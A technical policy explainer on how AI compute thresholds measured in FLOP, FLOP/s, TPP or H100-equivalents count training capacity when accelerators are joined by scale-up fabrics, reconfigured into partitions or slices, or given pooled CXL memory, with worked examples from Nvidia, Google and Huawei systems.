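# How compute thresholds measure training capacity when AI hardware is pooled or spread out

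## What do compute thresholds count?

A compute threshold is a level, measured in units of computation, above which an AI developer or an owner of AI hardware takes on legal duties or has to stop. Computation here means arithmetic. To train a model, a developer runs it over a large body of data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, and developers do it on accelerators, chips designed for such arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is no longer the newest accelerator, but it remains the usual standard for comparison.

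Lawmakers chose to count arithmetic operations for practical reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, that developers can estimate that computation before training, and that outsiders can check the estimate without seeing the model. The study also acknowledges that the link to capability has weakened, partly because developers now get better answers by using more computation when a model is in use.

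### Operations and operations per second

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, named after the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part). Peak rate is the most operations per second that hardware can theoretically perform, measured in FLOP/s. The two units are easy to confuse because some papers, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), write FLOP/s as FLOPS, which differs from FLOP only by the final S.

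A run threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal rule applies to a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, a rule that *Beyond Training* (2026) lists as in force. A hardware threshold is a number of chips or a peak rate above which a legal rule applies to a cluster, site, buyer or customer. US Executive Order 14110, which was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required companies to report clusters with a peak rate above 10^20 FLOP/s. A model crosses a run threshold during training, but a cluster can exceed a hardware threshold from the day its owner switches it on, even if no one ever trains a model there.

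Some proposals set thresholds for both training compute and hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four give numerical thresholds, and three of those combine a threshold in FLOP with one in FLOP/s or chips.

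### From chips to training compute

The two quantities meet in one formula, which Erben and colleagues give as the hardware-based way to estimate training compute:

training compute = chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × seconds

The European Commission (2025) also lists a hardware-based approach in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. Utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak rate that a training run achieves.

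Training on 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation uses about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP. One H100 has a peak rate of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers, so 1,000 have a peak rate of 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the run achieves 3.96 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 2,592,000 seconds. The total is just over the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban a run, and about a tenth of the European threshold.

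Utilisation is the least certain factor in that product. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Over the same 30 days, the same 1,000 chips would deliver about 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% and 1.5 × 10^24 at 60%. Utilisation falls when chips wait for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) adds weak networks between chips and immature software, which a chip count does not measure. On software, the paper cites analysts who judged AMD's MI300X less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, despite its higher peak rate.

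Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives a training time of 68 days, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues report for large runs.

A hardware threshold leaves out time, so whoever sets one has to assume, openly or not, how long a training run will last. A cluster at the executive order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation, takes 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, which was the order's reporting threshold for most training runs. Sixteen H100s at the same utilisation need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The limit in Scher and colleagues' proposal would therefore keep a single unmonitored cluster far from a banned run, but not from one that needs approval. These calculations assume that the cluster works alone.

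### One chip, several counts

A chip's peak rate depends on how precisely it stores numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and is less exact, and an 8-bit number halves the memory again. According to Pilz and colleagues, developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s and have since begun to move to 8-bit. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. The 1,000 chips in the example therefore have a peak rate of 1 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits or 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 8 bits, and their month of work comes to 1 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

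US export officials deal with this through total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, companion to a 2025 book on superintelligence, spells the formula out:

TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS are trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. "Non-sparse" excludes the higher rates that chips reach when half of a model's parameters are zero. For an H100 at 16 bits, the result is 990 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits, the result is the same (1,980 × 8) because the rate doubles while the bit length halves.

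The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, rewrote the US chip control in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), partly to simplify exporters' calculations. Under the rules as of 26 August 2026, licence applicants must state the total aggregated TPP of each AI item they want to ship. An older US definition, of a "supercomputer", specified the number format. The October 2022 text, as quoted by the consultancy KPMG, sets the threshold at 100 petaflops (10^17 FLOP/s) at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a given volume of space. Multiplying the rate by the bit length gives the same result in both cases.

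An H100-equivalent is the peak rate of one H100, which the draft treaty fixes at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 15,840 TPP. The treaty also uses the number 15,840 in a different unit, for the combined peak rate of 16 H100s in trillions of operations per second. Those 16 chips have a TPP of 253,440.

Not everyone calculates H100-equivalents from the same number format. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of large clusters, divides a machine's highest rate in any format by the H100's 8-bit rate. By this method, Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 37,632 AMD chips, counts as 7,283 H100-equivalents. But Frontier runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so dividing its 16-bit rate by the H100's 16-bit rate gives about 14,560. Epoch AI warns that the unit "isn't a well defined measurement" and offers it as a rough guide. That is enough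 for a database, but a legal text that didn't define "H100-equivalent" would leave room to dispute a machine's count by a factor of two.

The table converts the hardware thresholds in *How to Catch a GPU* and the one in the executive order into H100 equivalents. A "regulated" threshold triggers licensing or monitoring, and a "strict" threshold triggers a ban. The last column shows how long hardware exactly at each threshold would take to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. All figures are calculated and rounded.

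| Hardware threshold | H100s, 16-bit count | H100s, 8-bit count | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents (Scher) | 16 | 16 | 50 years (at 16 bits) |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (Miotti, regulated) | 100 | 50 | 8 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (Aguirre, regulated) | 1,000 | 500 | 290 days |
| 10^19 FLOP/s (Miotti, strict) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 29 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Aguirre, strict; Executive Order 14110) | 100,000 | 50,000 | 3 days |

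Only the row in H100-equivalents stays the same when the number format changes, because the draft treaty adds up TPP. For training runs, the draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or the total in the format used, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit run on a fixed set of H100s counts for twice as much as a 16-bit run of the same length and utilisation. This rule makes sense for a regulator who prefers to overcount. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend assuming the smallest format and using its peak rate when several formats share the same chips. Anyone drafting both a run threshold and a hardware threshold should know that changing the format changes how much a run counts but may not change how much the hardware counts.

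### Why regulators look at hardware

One reason to count chips, even when the concern is a model, is that they can be counted earlier. A developer knows a model's exact training compute only when training has ended, but the chips have to be in place before it begins. In the timeline that Erben and colleagues draw up, developers plan their infrastructure three to twelve months ahead.

Chips are also physical objects, and large numbers of them are easy to notice. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the largest data centers use too much power and land to hide, so satellite images and grid data are enough to track them.

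*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes, including the EU AI Act and the former US order, depend on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Erben and colleagues note that a developer might under-report a model's training compute or not report the model at all. A hardware count helps with both problems, because a regulator can use it to work out who could have carried out a large run and the most compute each of them could have used. A company with only 1,000 H100s, running them for three months at 60% utilisation, reaches 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision, so it cannot have trained a 10^25 FLOP model in that time at that precision.

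The ceiling is only weak evidence that a company did train a model that large. The company may have used its chips that quarter to answer users' questions instead, and Erben and colleagues accept that estimates from a customer's available hardware give only an upper bound. The ceiling also holds only if the company can use no other chips. It fails if the company can bring in chips that the regulator listed under another site or another owner, and whether that is possible depends on how training divides among chips.

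### How many chips train one model

A single H100 at 40% utilisation would take about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. A large model also wouldn't fit on it. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of one H100. Developers therefore split the work across chips in three main ways. They usually use all three at once, and each has different requirements for the links between chips.

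In data parallelism, every group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After each step, the groups average their gradients (lists of proposed corrections, one for each parameter) so that all copies stay identical. For a model of 405 billion parameters, each copy's gradient again takes up 810 gigabytes, at two bytes per correction. Rahman gives 400 gigabits per second or more as the standard for connections in modern data centers. A single 400-gigabit link would take about 16 seconds to carry the gradient, so large clusters run many links side by side. However, the exchange happens only once per step, and much of it can take place while the chips are still calculating. Researchers have also found ways for the copies to run many steps between exchanges.

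Pipeline parallelism splits the model itself into stages. A model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. One group of chips holds the first layers and passes its intermediate results to the group that holds the next, and corrections later travel back along the same path. Little data crosses each boundary, some tens of kilobytes in each direction for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a model of this size. The drawback is idle time, since the last stage cannot start until the first results reach it. With p stages of equal speed and a batch cut into m portions, the idle share of the time under a simple schedule is (p − 1) / (m + p − 1). For eight stages and 32 portions, this is 18%.

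Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer. Each chip computes part of the layer's result, and the chips must combine their parts before any of them can continue. In the common design, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. A 100-layer model therefore needs 400 exchanges for each portion of data, compared with two at each boundary between pipeline stages. The chips have little other work to do during these 400 exchanges, so developers run tensor parallelism over their fastest and shortest links, and run pipeline and data parallelism over the slower network between servers.

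The same 1,000 chips can thus form one training system or many small ones, depending on how they are connected. The capacity formula accounts for these connections only through utilisation, which a hardware threshold leaves out. A total in FLOP/s or TPP is a sum over chips, so it is the same whether the chips share a rack or sit on different continents.

Pilz and colleagues considered four boundaries for "one system" in their dataset: a building, a campus, a fixed radius, or any set of chips able to train a large model together. The last is closest to what they wanted to measure, but they chose the campus because public reports almost never describe the network connections well enough to tell which chips can train together. They acknowledge that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips at several campuses. They also kept machines with poor networks in the dataset, reasoning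 that an owner can upgrade the network for perhaps 10% to 20% of the system's cost.

Rahman observes that proposals for governing compute often assume that frontier training needs large, detectable clusters. Hardware thresholds assume, more narrowly, that the chips a regulator adds together are the same chips that can train a model together.

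## How are separate accelerators joined into one training system?

Chips can train a model together only if the links between them let them exchange results fast enough. Engineers judge a link by its bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and its latency (how long data takes to arrive). Both usually get worse with distance, as links extend beyond a single server to the rack, the data hall and the next building. Data parallelism can use slower links than tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest ones.

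### From the server to the next building

The shortest links run inside a server. PCIe, the standard connector for add-on cards, links accelerators to the server's processor. *Survey of Disaggregated Memory* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the bandwidth of a full-width slot as 128 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in version 5 and 256 GB/s in version 6. Nvidia also uses its own link, NVLink, to connect its accelerators, which it calls GPUs, directly to one another. On a board with eight H200s, each GPU has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

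A scale-up fabric extends links of this kind beyond a single server. According to Nvidia, NVLink could connect at most eight GPUs until the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) each. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) lists 3.6 TB/s per GPU for the rack's 2026 successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

Data travels between racks over the scale-out network, usually Ethernet or a similar technology called InfiniBand. Each GPU in a GB200 rack has a network card that carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second (GB/s). Nvidia describes NVLink as 36 times faster than 400-gigabit Ethernet, but that figure compares NVLink's speed in both directions combined with Ethernet's speed in one. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 900 GB/s for NVLink in one direction, which is 18 times faster than Ethernet in one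 direction.

The ratio of NVLink speed to network speed has since halved, because the GB300 rack kept the GB200's NVLink speed and doubled the network card's speed to 800 gigabits per second. Vera Rubin doubles both speeds. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a reprint of Nvidia's own description, lists its network speed as 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU. StorageReview prints the figure as 1.6 terabytes, which is eight times too high. A rule that includes a network speed should state whether it is in bits or bytes, and whether it covers one direction or both.

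The table shows how long one link of each kind would take to carry 810 gigabytes, the size of the gradient of the 405-billion-parameter model in the previous section. The bandwidths are for one direction, so the PCIe and NVLink figures are half the makers' totals.

| Link | One-way bandwidth per chip | Time for 810 GB |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5, inside a server | 64 GB/s | 13 seconds |
| NVLink, eight H200s in a server | 450 GB/s | 1.8 seconds |
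| NVLink, GB200 rack | 900 GB/s | 0.9 seconds |
| NVLink, Vera Rubin rack | 1,800 GB/s | 0.45 seconds |
| Scale-out network, GB200 | 50 GB/s | 16 seconds |
| Scale-out network, Vera Rubin | 200 GB/s | 4 seconds |

Makers publish less about latency. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe a Huawei system with 384 accelerators on one scale-up fabric. They report that sending data between servers rather than within one adds less than a microsecond. They also timed a complete exchange, in which 256 processors gather results from one another, at 149 microseconds on Huawei's fabric and 360 microseconds on Nvidia H800s that used a scale-out network. The comparison comes from Huawei and mixes the effects of the network, the chips and the software, so it only roughly shows how the two layers differ.

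In *Terminology*, Google Cloud promises "sub-millisecond latency" for larger groups of machines inside its data centers. Between buildings, cable length begins to matter because light takes about five microseconds to travel each kilometre of optical fibre.

Google has published the largest figures for joined hardware. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, describe a scale-out network called Virgo that connects more than 134,000 of Google's TPU 8t accelerators. It has a total bandwidth of 47 petabits per second, or about 350 gigabits per second for each chip. They say Google's software can extend training to more than a million chips, which would presumably fill several buildings, but they give no bandwidth or latency for the links beyond one Virgo network. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* claims "near-linear scaling" up to a million chips, meaning that twice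 the chips do almost twice the work. This is a claim about the system's design, since no training run of that size has been published.

### What joining changes

Joining chips affects how much of their peak rate a single training run can use and how large a model they can train at a reasonable speed, but it does not raise the peak rate itself.

Training a larger model takes more memory. The parameters, the gradient and several running averages commonly take up about 16 bytes per parameter in total, so a model of 405 billion parameters needs about 6.5 terabytes. The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack have 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, enough to hold all of this data within reach of the rack's fastest links. Eight of those GPUs have only 1.5 terabytes. A larger scale-up fabric isn't strictly necessary, since Meta trained a model of this size on H100s in eight-GPU servers, but it lets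 developers use tensor parallelism across more chips with less waiting.

Google's experience with an older accelerator, the TPU v4, gives an idea of the effect on utilisation. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) report in *TPU v4* that a large language model trained at about 60% of peak rate on average, the top of the usual range. They also found that changing both the pattern of links between the same number of chips and the way developers divided the model made training 1.2 to 2.3 times faster, so the gain can't be attributed to the links alone. In the best case, the chips' training capacity more than doubled while every hardware count stayed the same.

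### Composing a system from a pool

Composable hardware lets software decide which chips form a system. Suppose a researcher asks for 36 GPUs. Every GPU in the pool is already cabled to a shared set of switches, so nobody needs to move equipment. A controller, which is a program that tracks free GPUs and the links between them, picks 36 that share fast connections. It then sets the switches so that these GPUs can exchange data with one another and, if the operator wants isolation, with no others. The job runs on the 36 GPUs as one system. When it ends, the controller marks them as free, and the next user may get some of the same GPUs in a different combination.

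In fully disaggregated hardware, processors, memory and accelerators sit in separate units, and the controller also decides which processor each accelerator works for. Wang and colleagues call this composable disaggregated infrastructure. It can be built with Compute Express Link (CXL), an open standard that lets processors and devices share memory outside their own server. *Next-Gen Computing Systems with Compute Express Link* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that version 3 allows several levels of switches, enough to compose systems across a rack. But it also reports that most CXL hardware was still at the prototype stage at the end of 2024. In one language-model experiment it describes, data had to detour through the main processor because the researchers had no accelerators that supported CXL.

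The large AI systems from Nvidia, Google and Huawei, which are in commercial use, are composable in a narrower sense. Their accelerators stay in servers with their processors, and software changes which accelerators can exchange data over the fastest links. Huawei's software can also match processors with accelerators in other servers, but Zuo and colleagues list physically separate processor and accelerator units as a future development.

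### Nvidia's 72-GPU domain

A GB200 NVL72 rack contains 18 trays with four GPUs each. NVLink switches connect all 72 GPUs into what Nvidia calls an NVLink domain. According to Nvidia's *NVLink Partitioning*, a domain can be either one NVL72 rack or two NVL36 racks cabled together. A rule that counted chips per rack would treat these two versions of the same system differently.

Operators can divide a domain into partitions, and the switches block all NVLink traffic between them. Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* gives an example in which an administrator replaces the default partition of 72 GPUs with two partitions of 36. The main purpose is to separate customers who share a rack. A partition can contain any set of servers in the domain but can't extend into another domain, and a GPU can belong to only one partition at a time. Changing partitions interrupts work, so Nvidia advises operators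 to schedule a maintenance window. The GPUs also have to restart before they report their new partition correctly.

For everyday jobs, operators have a faster method that doesn't change the partitions. Nvidia's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* describes a software object called a ComputeDomain, which groups the servers in a job and lets their GPUs share memory over NVLink. The software creates it when a user submits the job and removes it when the job ends. Larger jobs can span several racks, but they have to use the scale-out network between racks.

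The number of GPUs in a rack depends on whether packages or dies are counted. A modern accelerator is a package that contains two or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, records that Nvidia first announced the Vera Rubin rack as NVL144, counting two dies in each of its 72 packages, and later went back to NVL72. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) describes a larger rack with 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, which Nvidia originally called NVL576 because each GPU has four compute dies. Under a threshold stated in chips, the first rack could therefore count as 72 or 144 and the larger one as 144 or 576, although each rack's total in FLOP/s or TPP would be the same either way.

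### Google's optical switches

Google builds its TPU v4 supercomputer from blocks of 64 chips, each wired as a 4×4×4 cube. A block fills one rack, and a complete machine has 64 blocks, or 4,096 chips. Fixed electrical cables connect the chips within a rack, and optical links that software can reconfigure connect the blocks.

Each block is a cube with 16 optical links on each of its six faces, or 96 in total. Each link goes to the same switch as the matching link on the opposite face, so each block connects to 48 switches, and each switch connects to all 64 blocks. Inside the switch, tiny mirrors direct light from one fibre into another. By tilting the mirrors, the controller can connect any block to any other within milliseconds. The connected blocks form a slice, which works as a single system. Switches and optics make up less than 5% of the machine's cost.

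Google originally wanted the switches so that the machine could cope with failures. A machine of this size has 1,024 host servers, each responsible for four chips. If each server works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all of them work at the same moment only about 36% of the time. One failed server could block a large job if the cables were fixed, but with optical switches the controller replaces the block containing that server with a spare. The switches also make scheduling easier, because a job that needs 256 chips can use any four free blocks on a TPU v4 machine, whereas on the previous generation it had to wait for 256 neighbouring chips to become free.

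A slice keeps the same arrangement for the whole job, although Jouppi and colleagues say the switches don't require this. Slices have no optical connection to one another, which keeps customers separate on a shared machine.

For the 2026 generation, Google enlarged the scale-up fabric to 9,600 TPU 8t chips. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that optical switches can form slices of any size or shape within it. The full 9,600-chip machine has a peak rate of 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, equal to about 30,500 H100s in TPP. This exceeds the former US executive order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, but the machine falls below the threshold with 8-bit numbers because its rate is about half as high.

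### Huawei's CloudMatrix384

Huawei's design joins 384 Ascend accelerators and 192 processors over a fabric called Unified Bus. The system fills 16 racks, 12 for the 48 servers and four for the switches that connect them. Each server has seven switch chips, each linked to all 16 switch chips in its part of the central network. The links out of a server can together carry as much data as the links inside it, so servers don't compete for bandwidth when sending data out.

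Zuo and colleagues say that accelerators in different CloudMatrix384 servers lose less than 3% of the bandwidth they would have within one server. But when they tested an operation that sends data to different parts of a model, the bandwidth for each processor fell from 71 GB/s with eight processors to 54 GB/s with 256. They attribute this loss of about a quarter to their current software. Their tests cover running finished models for users, so they don't show what utilisation the system reaches in training.

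As with Nvidia, the count depends on the definition of a chip. *CloudMatrix384* has 384 accelerator packages but 768 dies. According to *StrataCL* (2026), each die has its own 64 GB of memory, and the link between the two dies in a package carries up to 540 GB/s. The equivalent link in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs carries 10 TB/s. Zuo and colleagues treat each Ascend die as a separate processor in their tests.

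Huawei's cloud software can combine several servers into what it calls a logical supernode instance, start a customer's job and later release the servers. A job often needs a group of accelerators that all share the fast fabric, and smaller systems leave a larger share of their accelerators idle because too few are free to form the group a job needs. Zuo and colleagues simulated this with requests based on real customer demand. When customers asked for groups of about ten accelerators on average, a system of 384 kept over 94% of its accelerators in use, compared with less than 91% for a system of 224. Regardless of regulation, cloud companies therefore have a commercial reason to build larger fabrics and divide them more often.

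### One machine on Monday and Tuesday

A TPU v4 machine with all 4,096 chips installed has 64 blocks of 64 chips each. On Monday, its operator could join 48 of the blocks into one slice of 3,072 chips and keep the rest as spares. On Tuesday, the operator could divide the same 48 blocks into 14 slices: two of 512 chips, four of 256 and eight of 128.

Google uses slices of all these sizes. In a sample that Jouppi and colleagues took on one day in November 2022, about 43% of slices had 64 chips or fewer, and about 8% had between 2,048 and 3,072. No larger size made up as much as 0.1% of the sample.

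A TPU v4 can perform at most 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The table assumes 60% utilisation for every slice size and shows what an inspector could record on each day.

| Inspector's record | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| H100-equivalents installed | 1,138 | 1,138 |
| Slices in use | 1 | 14 |
| Chips in the largest slice | 3,072 | 512 |
| Largest slice the switches could form | 4,096 | 4,096 |
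| FLOP from the largest slice in use, if kept for 30 days | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^23 |

A 30-day run on Monday's slice would exceed 10^24 FLOP, the level at which a ban applies under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. None of Tuesday's slices could exceed that level in 30 days, although each could complete a run large enough to need approval. But an inspector who recorded only Tuesday's slices would learn very little about what the machine can do, because the operator could restore Monday's arrangement as soon as the jobs finished. The number of chips installed and the largest slice the switches could form are better guides.

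A developer could exceed Tuesday's figure even while the slices stay separate, because their host servers still share the data center's ordinary network and could use it for data parallelism across several slices. The same applies to Nvidia's partitions, which Nvidia says isolate only NVLink traffic and don't affect other networks or storage. An inspector would therefore need to record the scale-out network as well as the scale-up fabric.

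Training compute also depends on how long an arrangement lasts. In a day, Monday's slice delivers about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers save the state of a model at regular intervals so that they can resume after a failure, and a run can continue later on a slice of a different size. To work out how much training compute one model received, an inspector would need records of every slice used to train it over the whole run, which two visits a month apart can't provide.

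Nvidia's systems already produce some of the necessary information. Each GPU reports a cluster UUID, which identifies its NVLink domain, and a clique ID, which identifies its partition. An inspector could use the cluster UUID to see which GPUs the operator could join over NVLink, and the clique ID to see which ones currently share a partition. The readings need checking, though. In the example in *NVLink Partition Management*, GPUs that had not yet restarted showed outdated clique IDs, and one tray showed a different cluster UUID from the other trays listed for the same rack. Neither identifier records which model the GPUs were training.

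A "cluster" has no fixed size. In Nvidia's identifier, it means an NVLink domain, which has 72 GPUs on a GB200 rack. For Google Cloud, it means a collection of blocks on a high-speed network, and each block may contain several NVLink domains. Gupta and Mugazambi describe taking training "beyond a single cluster" and, in the next sentence, refer to a million chips in "a single training cluster". An operator asked to declare the size of its largest cluster could use any of these meanings in good faith.

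## What does pooled memory add to training capacity?

Extra memory, like faster links, can let a set of accelerators train a larger model without raising their peak computing rate. An operator can add memory to a server, or borrow it from a pool, without adding a chip that a regulator would count.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

The usual estimate of 16 bytes per parameter assumes mixed-precision training, in which chips calculate with 16-bit numbers but keep a 32-bit copy of every parameter, because small corrections would otherwise vanish in rounding. The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into corrections, needs memory too. Adam, one of the most popular, keeps two running averages per parameter. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in training, derived the total, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises it:

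| Training state | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 |
| Copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

Scher and colleagues set their hardware threshold at sixteen H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s with 80 GB each have 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with an accelerator. At 16 bytes per parameter, that holds the training state of a model with 80 billion parameters.

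In practice the limit is lower, because the chips also need room for activations, the intermediate results used to calculate the gradients. *Analysis and Optimized CXL-Attached Memory Allocation for Long-Context LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liaw and Chen, 2025) gives a formula for a memory-saving method that stores only the input to each layer and recalculates the rest. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-72B (80 layers, with 8,192 numbers per token passed between layers), the formula gives about 1.3 MB per token, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs 42 GB.

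The figure of 16 bytes is a convention. In *MegaTrain*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) count a minimum of 12 because they leave out the 32-bit copy. Liaw and Chen's system also stores 32-bit gradients, for a total of 20. The same 16 H100s could hold the state of a model with 107 billion parameters at 12 bytes each, or 64 billion at 20.

### Moving training state out of the accelerator

Researchers were moving training state into cheaper memory years before anyone tested memory pools for training. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes a system that keeps the 16-bit parameters on the GPU but stores the 32-bit copy and Adam's averages in the server's ordinary memory, where the main processor updates the parameters. The system can also delay each update by one step so that the processor and GPU work at the same time.

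Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Infinity*, added solid-state drives (SSDs) as a further layer of memory. They estimated that fitting a trillion-parameter model for training took 800 Nvidia V100 accelerators. The largest models had grown a thousandfold in three years, while the memory of a GPU had grown only fivefold. They claimed that by using GPU, CPU and SSD memory together, existing clusters could fit models with tens or even hundreds of trillions of parameters, though a cluster that can fit a model may still be unable to train it in a reasonable time.

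MegaTrain goes further and keeps all the training state in ordinary memory. The software copies one layer's parameters to the GPU, then copies the next layer's while the GPU works on the first. It sends gradients back to ordinary memory, and the main processor updates the parameters. On a single H200 with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters. At 12 bytes per parameter, the largest model's training state takes 1.44 terabytes, about ten times the H200's 141 GB of memory. *Horizon-LM* (2026) reports the same maximum on the same hardware and concludes that ordinary memory, not GPU memory, sets the limit for training on one machine.

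Slow memory is good enough here because the GPU uses each copied layer for a whole batch of tokens. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, a step on about 163,000 tokens took 27 seconds, while copying the model's 16-bit parameters once takes about half a second even over an older PCIe 4 link. MegaTrain sustained 114 trillion operations per second with a 32-billion-parameter model on an A100, an older Nvidia accelerator. That is 37% of the chip's peak rate of 312 trillion, well within the usual range of utilisation.

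Software makes a large difference to utilisation. With a 14-billion-parameter model on the same A100, MegaTrain reached 39% and an earlier offloading system only 3%, although Yuan and colleagues tuned both systems themselves. They tested one GPU at a time and trained existing models further rather than training from scratch. The 120-billion-parameter model was also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

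### How servers use a CXL pool

The slots on a server's board limit how much ordinary memory it can hold, while other servers may have memory to spare. *CXL-ClusterSim* (Goswami, Babaie and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft finding that up to 25% of the memory in its cloud servers is stranded. Compute Express Link (CXL) lets operators put memory in a separate unit and assign it to whichever server needs it.

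Such a unit can pool memory or share it. In pooling, each segment of memory belongs to at most one server at a time, and a program called the fabric manager can reassign it. In sharing, several servers use the same segment at once. If eight servers each need the same 160 GB of parameters, pooling takes 1,280 GB and sharing takes 160 GB. According to Chen and colleagues, version 2 of CXL introduced pooling through a switch and version 3 introduced fine-grained sharing.

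*CMM-MP* (Wasef, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a Samsung device that supports both. Each server has one device in a slot, and an Ethernet switch connects the devices. When a server starts, its device reports the capacity of the entire pool, and the server reserves an address range of that size. A management program then activates only the segments meant for that server.

When an application reads an address in the range, the device looks it up in a table that lists which device holds each segment. It then returns the data from its own memory or fetches it over Ethernet from the device that holds it. The application needs no changes, since it treats the pool as ordinary memory. Shared segments are harder to use because the devices don't guarantee the order in which requests from different servers take effect, so software has to coordinate those requests.

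### How fast is the pool?

The table compares the speeds of different kinds of memory. The last column shows how long reading 160 GB, the size of an 80-billion-parameter model's 16-bit parameters, would take at the given bandwidth. The latency figures are for a server's main processor, which does not normally read an accelerator's HBM.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Latency | Time to read 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
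| HBM on one H200 | 4,800 GB/s | n/a | 0.03 seconds |
| Ordinary server memory | about 200 GB/s | 0.08–0.14 microseconds | 0.8 seconds |
| CXL pool behind a switch | about 20 GB/s per GPU | 0.66 microseconds | 8 seconds |
| Samsung's pool, over Ethernet | 23 GB/s | 2.7 microseconds | 7 seconds |
| SSD | 5–14 GB/s | 10–40 microseconds | 11–32 seconds |

HBM is more than 200 times as fast as either pool. The Samsung figures come from a prototype with two servers and six devices. It held 288 GB, enough for the training state of an 18-billion-parameter model. The 23 GB/s figure is for one server reading from five remote devices at once. Wasef and colleagues tested the pool with a database and a vector search program but didn't connect GPUs, so their results are only indirect evidence about training.

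The other pool in the table was used in training. In *CXL-CCL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) connected three servers, each with one H100, to 768 GB of shared CXL memory. To exchange data, one GPU writes it to the pool and then sets a flag there, and the other GPUs wait for the flag before they read. They need the flags because the hardware doesn't signal to one server when another has finished writing.

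Llama-3-8B trained 1.11 times as fast through the memory pool as over a 200-gigabit InfiniBand network. That network is half as fast as the network card serving each GPU in a GB200 rack, so the comparison doesn't show that a pool can beat current AI networks. The advantage also may not hold with more servers. When Xu and colleagues emulated 12 servers sharing the same six memory cards, averaging gradients took 8.7 to 12.2 times as long as with three servers.

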